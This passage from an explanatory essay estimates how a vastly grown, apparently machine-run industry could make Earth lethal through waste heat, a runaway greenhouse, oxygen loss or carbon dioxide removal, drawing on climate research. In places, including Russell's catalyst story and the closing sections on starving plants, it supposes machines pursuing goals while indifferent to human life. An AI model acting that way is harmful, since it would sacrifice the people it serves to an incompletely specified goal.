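where P is the power that the panels collect, A is the share of sunlight that the planet reflects (about 0.3) and A<sub>s</sub> is the share that the panels reflect. If perfectly black panels supplied the reference industry, they would add 12 W/m² instead of 39.

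The two point out that this is a minimum, because it is calculated for panels that turn all the sunlight they absorb into useful power. Panels that convert a quarter of it have to absorb four times as much, and would then add 1.2 watts of heat for every watt of electricity. But clouds account for most of the 0.3. The surface reflects only about 12% of the light that reaches it, and open water about half that. Panels floating on the sea would therefore add almost no heat, while panels on bright desert sand could add more than a watt of heat per watt of electricity.

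Solar power is limited more by lack of area than by darkness. Sunlight reaching the surface averages about 185 W/m², so running the reference industry on panels of 25% efficiency would mean covering some 85% of the planet, oceans included. Covering all the land would supply only a third of the power needed. An industry of that size would probably need nuclear power or power from space, so the calculations below count all 39 W/m² it uses as new heat.

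### A planet with one temperature

Balbi and Lingam wanted to know how long a planet could stay habitable if its inhabitants' energy use kept growing. Their model gives the whole Earth a single surface temperature and sets the energy arriving at the surface equal to the energy leaving it:

S(1 − A)/4 + ½εσT<sup>4</sup> + Q = σT<sup>4</sup>.

The first term is absorbed sunlight. S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, 1,360 W/m². It is divided by 4 because the Earth intercepts a disc of sunlight and spreads it over a sphere with four times the disc's area. With 30% reflected, this comes to 238 W/m². The next term is infrared from the atmosphere, which absorbs a share ε of what the surface emits and sends half of that back down. Q is the waste heat. The right side is the surface's own radiation, which rises with the fourth power of its temperature T in kelvin. σ is a physical constant.

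Moving the atmospheric term to the right-hand side gives

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT<sup>4</sup>, with τ = 1 − ε/2.

Dividing this by the same equation without waste heat cancels both τ and σ. What remains is a formula for the warming ΔT above the starting temperature T<sub>0</sub>, which is 288 kelvin, or 15 °C:

ΔT/T<sub>0</sub> = (1 + 4Q/[(1 − A)S])<sup>1/4</sup> − 1.

For the reference industry, Q is 39 W/m², or 16.5% of the absorbed sunlight. The fourth root of 1.165 is 1.039, so the temperature rises 3.9% from 288 K, or about 11 °C.

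Balbi and Lingam use two thresholds for warming. The lower one, 6 °C, comes from simulations by Strona and Bradshaw in which the loss of some species killed off others that depended on them, until biodiversity collapsed worldwide. The higher one, 42 °C, would raise the average surface temperature to about 57 °C, at which models show the start of a moist greenhouse, a state in which the planet slowly loses its water to space. By their formula, 6 °C of warming takes 20 W/m² of waste heat, or about 520 times today's energy use, and 42 °C takes 172 W/m², or 4,400 times. Energy use would reach the first threshold after about nine doublings and the second after three more, however fast it grows.

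They conclude that growth of about 1% a year would end habitable conditions within roughly 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth, which they date to around 1800. Putting exactly 1% into their formulas gives 970 years for the 6 °C mark and 1,180 for the 42 °C mark. At 2%, closer to the average since 1800, the figures are 490 and 590 years. They repeated the calculation for planets around other kinds of star and found little difference.

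The dates are more reliable than the temperatures. Because growth is exponential, a tenfold error in the heat moves the date by only three or four doubling times. The temperatures assume that τ and A stay fixed, so even at 57 °C the air contains no more water vapour than it does now, no ice has melted and the clouds have not changed. The model also leaves out convection and the delay from the oceans. As a check, the two compared their formula with climate simulations of the United States and western Europe in 2100, with 1.2 W/m² of waste heat. The formula gave 0.36 °C of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. They call this good agreement and accept that the formula probably underestimates the real warming. The shortfall hardly matters at this level of warming, but it grows with the temperature.

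### What water vapour adds

Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, and water vapour is a strong greenhouse gas. Warming from any cause therefore adds water vapour to the air, which causes further warming. In Balbi and Lingam's formula, each extra watt per square metre warms the planet by about 0.3 °C. The figure for greenhouse gases is 0.8 °C, which comes from climate sensitivity and so already includes the effects of water vapour, clouds and melting ice.

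On that basis, the reference industry would warm the Earth by about 32 °C, to an average of 47 °C. The IPCC's likely range for climate sensitivity would give 26 to 42 °C of warming. All of these figures come from applying the rule far outside the conditions it was derived from.

People would not survive this warming outdoors. At Sherwood and Huber's rate, peak wet-bulb temperatures would reach about 55 °C in the worst lowlands and 45 °C at 3,000 metres, far above the lethal 35 °C. The ocean would delay the full warming by centuries, but 39 W/m² would heat its top 100 metres by about 4 °C in the first year. The planet could warm by 12 °C, enough to make most inhabited places deadly, within about a decade of the industry reaching full size. The industry would already have been heating the planet for years as it grew.

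The Antarctic ice sheet would stay cool longest. Its share of the waste heat would take about 500 years to melt it, though winds would bring more heat from elsewhere. Nothing grows on the ice, so anyone who took refuge there would have to bring food or the means to make it.

### The ceiling on outgoing radiation

The estimate of 32 °C depends on the Earth shedding more heat as it gets hotter, which a planet with oceans can do only up to a point. Much of the surface's infrared now escapes directly to space at wavelengths of about 8 to 12 micrometres, where water vapour absorbs weakly. As the air gets wetter, the vapour blocks these wavelengths too, and radiation can escape only from the upper atmosphere.

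In very wet air, the temperature at each height is the one at which steam and liquid water can coexist at that pressure. Heating the ground evaporates more water, which in effect adds steam at the bottom of the atmosphere. The upper layers, which emit the radiation that escapes to space, stay at the same pressures and temperatures, so the surface can warm by hundreds of degrees without increasing that radiation.

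Goldblatt, Robinson and colleagues (2013), in *Low simulated radiation limit for runaway greenhouse climates*, calculated this ceiling almost wavelength by wavelength and got 282 W/m², below the previously accepted 310. *Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets* (2025) lists two other published values, 276 and 293. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) notes that later studies have broadly confirmed the figure of 282.

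If a planet takes in more energy than the ceiling, it enters a runaway greenhouse and keeps warming until its oceans have evaporated. It stabilises only when the surface reaches somewhere between 1,100 and 1,350 °C, hot enough to emit radiation at shorter wavelengths that steam lets through.

Waste heat pushes a planet towards this limit on outgoing radiation by adding to the energy it must radiate. Goldblatt and Watson (2012) explain in *The Runaway Greenhouse* that extra carbon dioxide makes the surface hotter without changing how much energy the planet must radiate once it has adjusted. Carbon dioxide alone is therefore very unlikely to start a runaway, though they do not rule it out, because clouds and humidity in very hot air are poorly understood. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* describes planets that absorb too little starlight to cross the limit but cross it once tides heat their interiors.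 An industry's waste heat plays the same role in the energy budget as this tidal heating.

The Earth absorbs 239.4 W/m² of sunlight, so waste heat can add about 43 W/m² before the total reaches the ceiling of 282 W/m². Over the whole surface, that comes to 2.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> watts, about 1,100 times today's energy use and only slightly more than the reference industry. If the ceiling were 276 W/m², the reference industry would already push the total past it. The 172 W/m² that Balbi and Lingam's formula requires for a moist greenhouse is therefore far too high, because the Earth would have to radiate about 410 W/m², more than a planet with that much steam in its air can.

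The margin could be smaller than 43 W/m², since steam also absorbs sunlight. Goldblatt and colleagues found that a cloudless, steam-filled atmosphere would absorb 294 W/m² of today's sunlight, more than it could radiate. Such an Earth would stay hot even without industry. The real Earth avoids this because much of its air is dry and its clouds reflect more energy than they trap.

When the team allowed for both effects, they estimated the margin at 24 W/m² for the pre-industrial atmosphere, 18 W/m² with the greenhouse gases of a high-emissions path to 2100, and 8 W/m² in a more extreme case. At 30,000 ppm of carbon dioxide, no margin remained. Waste heat would use up the 24 W/m² margin if industry used 600 times today's energy, and the 8 W/m² margin if it used 200 times. An industry that had already released a great deal of carbon dioxide would therefore need much less waste heat to start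 a runaway.

### The moist greenhouse

A planet can also lose its water without crossing the ceiling. Today, a cold layer about 10 to 17 kilometres up freezes most of the water vapour out of rising air and keeps the stratosphere above it dry. As the surface warms, this layer climbs into thinner air, where the vapour that gets through makes up a larger share of the air. Goldblatt and Watson estimate that warming the surface from 17 to 57 °C would put 21 times as much water vapour in the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light then splits the water molecules, and their hydrogen escapes to space.

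In a moist greenhouse, the heat would kill people long before the planet lost its water. The average surface temperature is above 57 °C, the air is humid, and the poles are not much cooler than the tropics. Wolf, Shields and colleagues (2017), in *Constraints on Climate and Habitability for Earth-like Exoplanets*, estimate that a planet averaging about 82 °C would take around a billion years to lose an ocean the size of Earth's.

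### What three-dimensional models have changed

The ceiling of 282 W/m² comes from a model that represents the whole planet as a single column of air. Such models make the climate look fragile. In them, a moist greenhouse starts with just 1.5% more sunlight than the Earth gets now, according to *Climate Sensitivity to Carbon Dioxide and Moist Greenhouse threshold of Earth-like planets* (2019). Since 2013, several groups have used three-dimensional models with winds, clouds and seasons.

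In *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (2013), Leconte, Forget and colleagues found that a runaway needs 10% more sunlight than Earth receives today. Air that rises in the tropics loses its moisture as rain and sinks over the subtropics, and these dry regions radiate more than 282 W/m². In their model, the dry regions expanded as the planet warmed. Clouds added to the warming by moving higher, where they trapped more heat than they reflected. The stratosphere stayed dry enough to prevent any moist greenhouse before the runaway.

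Popp, Schmidt and Marotzke (2016), in *Transition to a Moist Greenhouse with CO2 and solar forcing*, got a different result from a simulated planet covered by water. With 3 to 5% more sunlight, or with 1,520 ppm of carbon dioxide, its average temperature jumped from about 25 °C to more than 57 °C. This happened because the tropical winds weakened, which let high, heat-trapping clouds spread into regions that had been clear. At higher temperatures the clouds became thick and reflective, and the climate stabilised. The researchers expect that the real Earth would need a larger increase in sunlight or carbon dioxide to make the same jump, because their planet started about 6 °C warmer.

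In an earlier model by Wolf and Toon, which included Earth's continents, the jump came at 12.5% more sunlight. Wolf and colleagues later found no stable climates with an average temperature between 42 and 57 °C. Climate sensitivity gives an average of 47 °C for the reference industry, which is within that range, so the planet would probably have kept warming past 47 °C.

All these teams simulated a brighter Sun, but a given amount of waste heat should have much the same effect as an equal amount of extra absorbed sunlight. The table converts between the two by assuming that the Earth still reflects 30% of the sunlight it receives.

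| Extra sunlight | Result in the model | Equivalent waste heat (W/m²) | Energy use compared with today's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5% | Moist greenhouse, planet covered by water | 7–12 | 180–300 times |
| 10% | Runaway greenhouse | 24 | 600 times |
| 12.5% | Moist greenhouse, planet with continents | 30 | 750 times |
| 16.5% | Not modelled; matches the reference industry | 39 | 1,000 times |

The models differ by a factor of about four in how much heat would trigger the runaway, and they disagree on whether the planet would pass through a moist greenhouse first. These are large disagreements for climate science, but an industry that keeps doubling would cover a factor of four in about two doublings. The reference industry is past the tipping point in all three models.

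Once it started, the change would be hard to reverse. Chaverot, Bolmont and Turbet (2023) followed a simulated planet past the tipping point in *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM*. Without carbon dioxide in the air, the runaway began at an average of 400 W/m² of sunlight, measured before any reflection. When they cut the sunlight to 375 W/m² with the surface already at 96 °C, the planet stayed hot, but at 350 W/m² it cooled and its steam condensed back into the sea. The Earth receives about 341 W/m², so switching off the industry at that stage might be enough to reverse the change. It would not have been enough on Popp and colleagues' water planet with 770 ppm of carbon dioxide in the air, where the hot climate persisted under today's Sun.

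### Boiling the oceans

Writing on AI risk sometimes describes machines boiling the oceans. The oceans hold about 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> kg of water at an average of roughly 4 °C. Heating all of it to 100 °C would take 0.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> joules, and turning it to steam would take another 3.2 × 10<sup>27</sup>, so literally boiling the oceans away would take about 3.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> joules. The reference industry would take about 5,900 years to produce that much heat. The deuterium in the sea could supply about 4,000 times that much energy.

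Even 5,900 years is too short, because it assumes that none of the heat escapes. In Chaverot and colleagues' main simulation, the runaway planet took in only about 12 W/m² more than it radiated, and its surface took more than a century to warm by 80 °C. At that rate, the whole ocean would take around 20,000 years to evaporate. An industry ten times the size of the reference industry could evaporate it in several hundred years.

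Some of the sea would stay liquid until the surface reached 374 °C, above which water has no separate liquid and gas states. Goldblatt and Watson explain that the evaporated water adds its weight to the atmosphere, and the higher pressure raises the boiling point above 100 °C. Once the whole sea had evaporated, surface pressure would be about 270 times today's.

People would have died long before any of this. Ten years of heat from the reference industry would be about enough to make most inhabited places deadly, but that is less than a five-hundredth of the heat needed to boil the oceans. The heat would also threaten the machines early on, since ordinary industrial chips fail above about 85 °C. Whether their owners would let temperatures rise that far is a separate question.

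### Heat from AI computing today

Some recent warnings apply this reasoning to existing computers. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue that the main limit on AI's growth in the coming decades will be the Earth's capacity to shed heat, rather than data or money. They give no figure for that limit. They accept that solar and wind power redirect energy already flowing through the climate, which is nearly right. They also hope that AI will save more energy elsewhere in the economy than it uses.

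A sequel, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), does give a number, predicting that humanity will breach critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years. Zhu and Zhu take 1.5 °C of global warming as the threshold and put the present at 0.3 °C short of it. They multiply 0.3 °C by an estimate of the climate's heat capacity, 4.76 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules per degree, to get a remaining allowance of 1.42 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules. They then divide this by the heat the Earth gains each year, 2.19 × 10<sup>22</sup> joules, to get 6.5 years.

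That yearly gain is the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy the planet absorbs and the energy it radiates. Zhu and Zhu use a figure of 1.36 W/m² and call the result "un-emitted waste heat", but it is mostly sunlight. It builds up because greenhouse gases hold back infrared and because cleaner shipping fuel has left fewer reflective particles in the air. They describe AI's heat as "currently a minor factor" and say that the 6.5 years would apply even without AI. The countdown is an estimate of when ordinary global warming will reach 1.5 °C. That much warming would do serious harm, but the calculation does not show that ecosystems would collapse worldwide at that point.

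Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, based on International Energy Agency data that seem to cover all data centres and so overstate AI's share. That electricity becomes about 5 × 10<sup>10</sup> watts of heat, or 0.0001 W/m² over the Earth's surface. The Earth's energy imbalance is some 13,000 times larger. At the 2024 rate, heat from data centres would take about 85,000 years to use up the allowance that Zhu and Zhu calculate, even if none of it escaped to space. Data centres have grown since then, but even a tenfold increase would leave their heat far too small to matter to the global climate. The carbon dioxide from the power stations that supply them has a larger effect.

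Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if the world's energy use grew by 15% a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100 °C in 67 years, compared with about 1,000 years at 1% growth. The 15% is the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand, which is only about 1/400 of the world's energy use. If only AI's demand grew that fast from its 2024 level, the surface would take over a century to reach 100 °C.

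Their model also leaves out water vapour, an error that makes the danger look more distant than it is. By their formula, the surface would reach 100 °C at about 22,000 times today's energy use, but a runaway could start at about 1,100 times. If data centres' energy use grew by 15% every year from its 2024 level, Earth would warm by 12 °C in about 80 years, allowing for water vapour, and would reach the ceiling on outgoing radiation less than ten years later. Nachtrieb and Smith expect more expensive electricity and more efficient chips to slow the growth. They also expect companies to build data centres in orbit, which could radiate their heat straight to space.

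## Using up the oxygen and the carbon dioxide

Every fire takes oxygen out of the air, so people have been reducing the supply for as long as they have burned coal. The fall is hard to detect because the supply is so large. Ralph Keeling, a geochemist at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, has tracked it since 1989 by comparing the oxygen in air samples with the nitrogen, which barely changes. According to the Scripps O2 Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the air lost about 19 of every million oxygen molecules a year between 1992 and 2009. At that rate, air on the coast would take about 24,000 years to contain as little oxygen per breath as the air in La Rinconada, a Peruvian mining town at 5,100 metres.

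Industry would run out of fuel long before it used up the oxygen. Keeling, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of Changes in Atmospheric O2 on Human Physiology*, estimate that by 2018 the air had lost 0.13% of the oxygen it held before the industrial revolution. Burning fuel that contains 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon would use up 1.6% of the oxygen, lowering its share of the air from 20.9% to 20.6%. For someone at sea level, that would be like moving to a place about 130 metres higher. Burning that much fuel would also eventually warm the planet by 8–10 °C.

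People high in the mountains might gain a little oxygen. Air expands upwards as it warms, which lifts more of the atmosphere above them and raises the pressure at their altitude. In the high-emissions case that Keeling and colleagues modelled, with about 5 °C of warming, the rise in pressure more than makes up for the loss of oxygen at all altitudes above 3,600 metres.

Losing the forests would not suffocate anyone either. Plants release oxygen as they grow, but animals, fungi and microbes use up almost exactly as much when they eat or decompose what plants make. If all photosynthesis stopped and every plant, soil and frozen bog decayed completely, the air would lose 1.2% of its oxygen. Keeling and colleagues describe the rest as a geological deposit in the atmosphere. This oxygen built up over hundreds of millions of years, as mud buried a small part of the dead matter before it could rot.

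*The human physiological impact of global deoxygenation* (Martin, McKenna and Livina, 2016) discusses a model in which oxygen falls faster and faster, with potentially devastating results for human health. The model extends a parabola fitted to about 20 years of measurements. Keeling and colleagues object that this amounts to assuming that fuel use can grow forever, with no limit on supply. Automated industry might well grow that way for a while, but growth would only exhaust the fuel sooner.

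### Sinks in rock, sea and air

To lower oxygen on the coast to La Rinconada's level, an industry would have to remove about 45% of the oxygen in the air, or 5.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> kg. The oxygen would have to combine with something other than fossil fuel, and there are several candidates.

Organic carbon in rock is the most obvious material that could use up the oxygen. Each 12 kg of carbon takes 32 kg of oxygen, so removing enough oxygen to make the air unlivable would need 200,000 billion tonnes of carbon, at least 20 times what fossil fuels hold. Sedimentary rocks contain about 75 times the carbon needed, but most of it is too dilute to burn. A tonne of shale with 1% carbon would release about 330 megajoules if all the carbon burned, but heating a tonne of rock to 500 °C, roughly the temperature at which the carbon burns, takes about 450. No industry would mine this shale for energy, and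 digging up enough of it would strip a layer more than 50 metres thick from all the world's land.

Much of the iron in volcanic rock has combined with only part of the oxygen it can hold and will slowly take up more if air and water reach it. Each kilogram of oxygen reacts with about 7 kg of this iron. Such iron makes up roughly 7% of basalt, so an industry would have to expose 53 million billion tonnes of basalt and grind it fine, since air hardly penetrates solid rock. At 50 kilowatt-hours a tonne, the grinding alone would take 15 years of the reference industry's entire output, and the powder would then need years or centuries to react.

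Sulphides absorb more oxygen for their weight. Pyrite, or fool's gold, is a compound of iron and sulphur that takes up its own weight in oxygen as it turns to rust and sulphuric acid. Mines already expose pyrite to air, which is why streams below old workings often run orange. Lowering oxygen by 45% would take 530,000 billion tonnes of pyrite, and sedimentary rocks probably hold about twenty times that. The acid would react with limestone and release carbon dioxide. If limestone neutralised all the acid and the gas stayed in the air, the atmosphere would contain about 5% carbon dioxide, more than the 4% that counts as immediately dangerous.

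The last large sink for oxygen is the nitrogen in the air. Fertiliser plants turn nitrogen into ammonia and then turn some of the ammonia into nitrates, which contain three oxygen atoms for each nitrogen atom. Turning a tonne of nitrogen into nitrate removes 2.9 tonnes of oxygen from the air. The air has more than enough nitrogen for the job, which would use up only about 5% of it.

| Sink | Material needed for a 45% loss (billion tonnes) | Energy (joules) | Years of the reference industry's output |
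|---|---|---|---|
| Organic carbon | 200,000 | 6.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, released by burning | 10 |
| Iron in basalt | 53,000,000 of rock | 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, used in grinding | 15 |
| Pyrite | 530,000 | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, released by oxidation | 10 |
| Nitrogen, made into nitrate | 190,000 | 7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, used by chemical plants | 11 |

The table's figures of ten or fifteen years apply only if the whole industry does nothing else. Oxygen would fall far more slowly if the loss were a by-product of ordinary business. The world now makes about 150 million tonnes of nitrogen into ammonia a year. If production grew a thousandfold and all of it became nitrate, oxygen would take about 1,250 years to fall by 45%. Even this estimate leaves out the many species of bacteria that live by returning nitrogen to the air.

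Heat would also kill people before the loss of oxygen did. Burning carbon fast enough to lower oxygen by 45% in ten years would release as much heat as the reference industry does, enough to make most inhabited places deadly in about the same time.

### Carbon dioxide becomes dangerous before oxygen runs short

Fires add carbon dioxide to the air as they use up oxygen. Burning pure carbon replaces each molecule of oxygen with one of carbon dioxide. By the time the air reached 4% carbon dioxide, it would still be 17% oxygen, about as much as people breathe at 1,750 metres. When oxygen fell to the equivalent of La Rinconada's, carbon dioxide would be at more than 9%, close to the concentration at which people lose consciousness within minutes.

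If the reference industry ran entirely on carbon and the carbon dioxide stayed in the air, the atmosphere would reach 4% carbon dioxide in about four and a half years, and oxygen would fall to La Rinconada's level in ten. The industry would use up all the oxygen in 23 years, after burning 450,000 billion tonnes of carbon and releasing about 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> joules.

Burning oil or gas uses more oxygen per molecule of carbon dioxide than burning coal, because the hydrogen in these fuels also takes up oxygen to form water. The Scripps O2 Program puts the figure at 1.17 molecules of oxygen for coal, 1.44 for oil and 1.95 for natural gas. Even with gas, carbon dioxide would pass 4% shortly before oxygen fell to La Rinconada's level, and there is nowhere near enough gas to lower oxygen that far.

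Fires would also start to go out. *The Oxygen Bottleneck for Technospheres* (Balbi and Frank, 2023) examines how much oxygen a planet needs for metal smelting to be possible. It cites experiments in which paper became much less likely to ignite below 18.5% oxygen and would not burn at all at about 16%. Ordinary open-air burning would therefore stop after using up about a quarter of the oxygen. An industry could keep furnaces going by preheating the air or concentrating its oxygen, but both take energy, and by then it would be getting less from each tonne of fuel than it does today.

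Balbi and Frank think that even "post-biological" life would need oxygen in the air for large-scale industry. This seems right for an industry starting from nothing, since a civilisation that cannot light a fire will probably never build a reactor. But machines that already run on nuclear or solar electricity do not need fire, so they would not have this reason to protect the oxygen.

The order could reverse if something removed the carbon dioxide, for instance if the industry captured it and pumped it underground. Weathering rock also removes it, but at well under a billion tonnes of carbon a year, so it could keep up only if the burning were spread over hundreds of thousands of years.

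### Metalworks that add oxygen

A growing industry might just as easily raise the amount of oxygen in the air. Most metals come from ores in which they are bound to oxygen, and the Earth's crust is nearly half oxygen by weight. A blast furnace uses carbon to remove the oxygen from iron ore, producing carbon dioxide. Electrolysis removes it with an electric current, and if the electrodes contain no carbon, it produces oxygen gas. Smelting with hydrogen made by splitting water also adds oxygen to the air, because splitting the water releases its oxygen.

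Each tonne of iron made by electrolysis adds 0.43 tonnes of oxygen to the atmosphere. Ironworks now produce about 1.4 billion tonnes of new iron a year. A thousand times that output, all made by electrolysis, would release 600 billion tonnes of oxygen a year and raise the air from 21% to 25% oxygen in about 500 years. Splitting the ore would use less than 2% of the reference industry's energy. Making aluminium, silicon and titanium would add more oxygen, since their ores hold more of it per tonne of metal.

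People could breathe this air without trouble, but Balbi and Frank mention work suggesting that above 25% oxygen, lightning would start widespread fires that suppress vegetation on land. Other researchers think plants could persist above 30%, depending on how damp they are. The fires would partly correct the problem by slowing the burial of plant matter, but only over millions of years.

Making iron by electrolysis releases the oxygen in the ore, and the iron takes up the same amount when it eventually rusts, so the full cycle doesn't change the amount of oxygen in the air. When iron is made with carbon, the ore's oxygen ends up in carbon dioxide, and the iron still takes oxygen from the air when it rusts. That cycle uses exactly as much oxygen as burning the carbon would have. Industry can therefore use up oxygen in the long run only by oxidising something that was not oxidised when it came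 out of the ground. Machines might also remove oxygen on purpose to prevent rust, but they would need somewhere to put it.

### Stuart Russell's catalyst

The best-known story about AI and oxygen comes from *Human Compatible* (2019), by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In it, people ask a highly capable machine to stop the oceans turning acid. The machine develops a catalyst that sets off a very fast reaction between sea and air, which restores the water's natural chemistry but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, "leaving us to asphyxiate slowly and painfully".

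Losing a quarter of the oxygen would not make the air unlivable. It would lower the partial pressure of oxygen at sea level from 212 hPa to 159, which is what people breathe today at about 2,400 metres, interpolating between the altitudes that Keeling and colleagues list. Mexico City (2,240 metres), Addis Ababa (about 2,350) and Bogotá (2,600) each have millions of inhabitants.

The loss would still do a lot of harm. A few sensitive people get mountain sickness at 2,400 metres if they arrive quickly. In the Rocky Mountains, babies are about 100 grams lighter at birth for each kilometre of altitude. Emphysema patients living at 2,133 metres died two years younger, on average, than similar patients at 1,372 metres. People who live in the mountains would be much worse off. The air in Bogotá would be like the air at 4,850 metres today, and anyone above about 2,900 metres would be breathing less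 oxygen than the miners of La Rinconada do now. Tens of millions of people would have to move downhill.

Losing oxygen would affect fires more than breathing. Breathing depends on the partial pressure of oxygen, but a flame depends largely on the percentage of oxygen in the air, because the other gases absorb heat. A cook in Mexico City can light a stove because the thin air there is still 21% oxygen. After Russell's reaction, the air would be less than 17% oxygen even at sea level, and wood and paper would barely catch fire.

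The story's chemistry is harder to defend. A catalyst only speeds up reactions between substances that are already present, so it would not give the oxygen anything new to combine with. Reacting with the dissolved organic matter in the oceans would use up only about 0.2% of the oxygen, and the carbon dioxide produced would make the water more acidic.

Only a reaction with nitrogen could use up the rest of the oxygen. Chemists have known for about a century that nitrogen, oxygen and water would turn into dilute nitric acid if the reaction were not immeasurably slow. No known catalyst makes it run on its own at ordinary temperatures. If one did, and a quarter of the oxygen reacted, it would produce 7 × 10<sup>18</sup> moles of nitric acid, more than twice what the oceans can neutralise. The acid would drive most of the dissolved carbon out of the sea. That could raise carbon dioxide in the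 air to about 18,000 ppm, the opposite of what people had asked for. At such concentrations each doubling adds more forcing than the last, and Byrne and Goldblatt's formula gives about 23 °C of eventual warming. People would still have enough oxygen to breathe, but they would die of heat and hunger.

Russell uses the story to illustrate how a machine given an incomplete goal may sacrifice whatever the goal leaves out. He does not present it as a forecast, and his point does not depend on the figure of a quarter. But the story shows how easily the air's oxygen can seem more fragile than it is.

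### Starving the plants

Carbon dioxide would be much easier to use up than oxygen, because the air holds about 360 times less of it by weight. Machines might also have a use for the carbon, which can be made into plastics, fibres, graphite and diamond. Engineers have long hoped to build lightweight structures from carbon nanotubes. A solar-powered factory could take carbon from the air anywhere on Earth, without needing a mine or a railway.

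Plants would fail long before the carbon dioxide ran out, and how soon depends on how they capture it. Wheat, rice, soybeans, potatoes and nearly all trees use C<sub>3</sub> photosynthesis. The enzyme that captures carbon dioxide sometimes captures oxygen instead, which makes the plant lose carbon. This happens more often as carbon dioxide becomes scarcer. At about 50 ppm, the plant loses as much carbon as it gains and cannot grow. Many C<sub>3</sub> plants struggle well above that level, and at around 150 ppm some grow too poorly to set seed.

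Maize, sorghum, millet and sugar cane use C<sub>4</sub> photosynthesis. They concentrate carbon dioxide in the cells around the enzyme that captures it, so the enzyme rarely takes up oxygen instead, and they can keep growing slowly at carbon dioxide levels down to roughly 10 ppm. During the coldest parts of the ice ages, the air held about 180 ppm. Forests and grasslands survived, although experiments suggest that many C<sub>3</sub> plants grew about half as fast as they do now.

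Lowering carbon dioxide in the air from 428 ppm to 150 ppm would mean removing 590 billion tonnes of carbon. The sea would then begin to replace it, because seawater holds about 38,000 billion tonnes of dissolved carbon, over 40 times as much as the air, and releases some of it when the concentration in the air falls. The table includes a rough estimate of that release, based on the chemistry of average seawater. The cooling estimates use the standard formula for radiative forcing and a climate sensitivity of 3 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide.

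| Carbon dioxide (ppm) | Effect on plants | Carbon removed, air only (billion tonnes) | Carbon removed once the sea has responded fully (billion tonnes) | Eventual cooling since 1750 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Many C<sub>3</sub> plants barely reproduce | 590 | 3,400 | 3 |
| 50 | C<sub>3</sub> plants stop growing | 800 | 8,400 | 7 |
| 10 | C<sub>4</sub> plants stop growing | 890 | 15,000 | 14 |

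The sea responds slowly because only its surface touches the air, and the deep water takes centuries to come up. About 80 billion tonnes of carbon now pass from sea to air each year, and nearly the same amount passes back. If the air held only 150 ppm of carbon dioxide, much less would pass back, and the sea would at first release about 50 billion tonnes a year more than it took in. An industry that removed carbon from the air faster than this could starve the plants before the deep water came up.

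Capturing carbon dioxide and splitting it into carbon and oxygen might take 800 kilojoules for every 12 grams of carbon, about twice the theoretical minimum. The reference industry could then bring the air to 150 ppm with 23 days of its output. Removing everything in the table's last row, including what the sea released, would take about 19 months. The industry would not have to be very large to match the sea's release at 150 ppm. Removing the necessary 50 billion tonnes a year would take about five times the world's present energy use.

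Ordinary demand for products such as plastic could be enough to lower carbon dioxide to 150 ppm. The world makes over 400 million tonnes of plastic a year, containing roughly 350 million tonnes of carbon. Making a thousand times as much, with all the carbon taken from the air, would cause the drop in about two years if the sea released no carbon dioxide. The sea's releases might delay it by a few months. Of all the ways to make the air lethal by removing something from it in bulk, this one requires the smallest industry.

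Machines are much less certain to take carbon from the air. A factory has to process at least 5,600 tonnes of air to collect a tonne of carbon, while eight or nine tonnes of limestone contain the same amount, and coal is mostly carbon already. Air is the better source only where digging and transport cost more than moving so much air, or where the machines are small and spread out. Carbon from the air would also become more expensive as carbon dioxide grew scarce. At 10 ppm, each tonne would take 43 times as much air as it does now, and any industry trying to keep costs down would probably have switched to rock. At 150 ppm, it would take only about three times as much, so scarcity alone might not stop extraction in time to save the wheat.

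A more troubling reason for machines to remove carbon dioxide is to cool the planet. Lowering carbon dioxide to 10 ppm would offset about 20 W/m² of the reference industry's 39 W/m² of waste heat. Shading the planet might take fewer resources, but it would also reduce the sunlight reaching the machines' solar panels. People have asked for less carbon dioxide for decades, so the early stages would look like a success, but an industry indifferent to life would have no reason to stop at the preindustrial level of 280 ppm.

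Without so much waste heat, cooling would worsen the hunger. The table's 3 °C of cooling at 150 ppm is about half the difference between the last ice age and the pre-industrial climate, and it would do the most harm to C<sub>4</sub> crops, most of which need warm summers. At 10 ppm, greenhouse warming would be 18 W/m² lower than in 1750. In some climate models, a drop of 15–20 W/m² is enough for sea ice to spread to the equator, because ice reflects sunlight and so causes more cooling. The oceans would delay this by decades or longer.

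Some of the damage would repair itself if the machines stopped. Dead plants and soils would rot and release carbon dioxide. The figures Keeling and colleagues give for this decay imply a release of more than 4,000 billion tonnes of carbon, several times what the air holds today. Seeds in the soil could sprout once the concentration recovered. In the meantime, people could grow food fairly simply in sealed greenhouses. Commercial growers already add carbon dioxide to greenhouses, and heating limestone can supply ample amounts. Sealed greenhouses would protect their owners well, but the world has far too few to feed eight billion people.

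### A billion-year forecast

Even without industry, Earth is heading for a shortage of carbon dioxide. The Sun is slowly brightening, which warms the planet and makes rock weather faster, and weathering removes carbon dioxide from the air. Ozaki and Reinhard (2021), in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, modeled this many times under different assumptions. Oxygen stayed above 1% of its present level for another 1.08 billion years on average, then dropped sharply as plants ran short of carbon dioxide. Graham and colleagues, cited in *The Oxygen Valve on Hydrogen Escape Since the Great Oxidation Event* (2025), estimate that the biosphere itself could last up to another 1.6–1.86 billion years.

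Ozaki and Reinhard call the loss of oxygen "rapid" by the standards of a planet. After the plants died, the decay of the organic matter they left behind would use up the 1.2% that Keeling and colleagues calculate. Slow reactions with rock and volcanic gases would take millions of years to remove the rest. People would starve without plants long before the air had too little oxygen to breathe.

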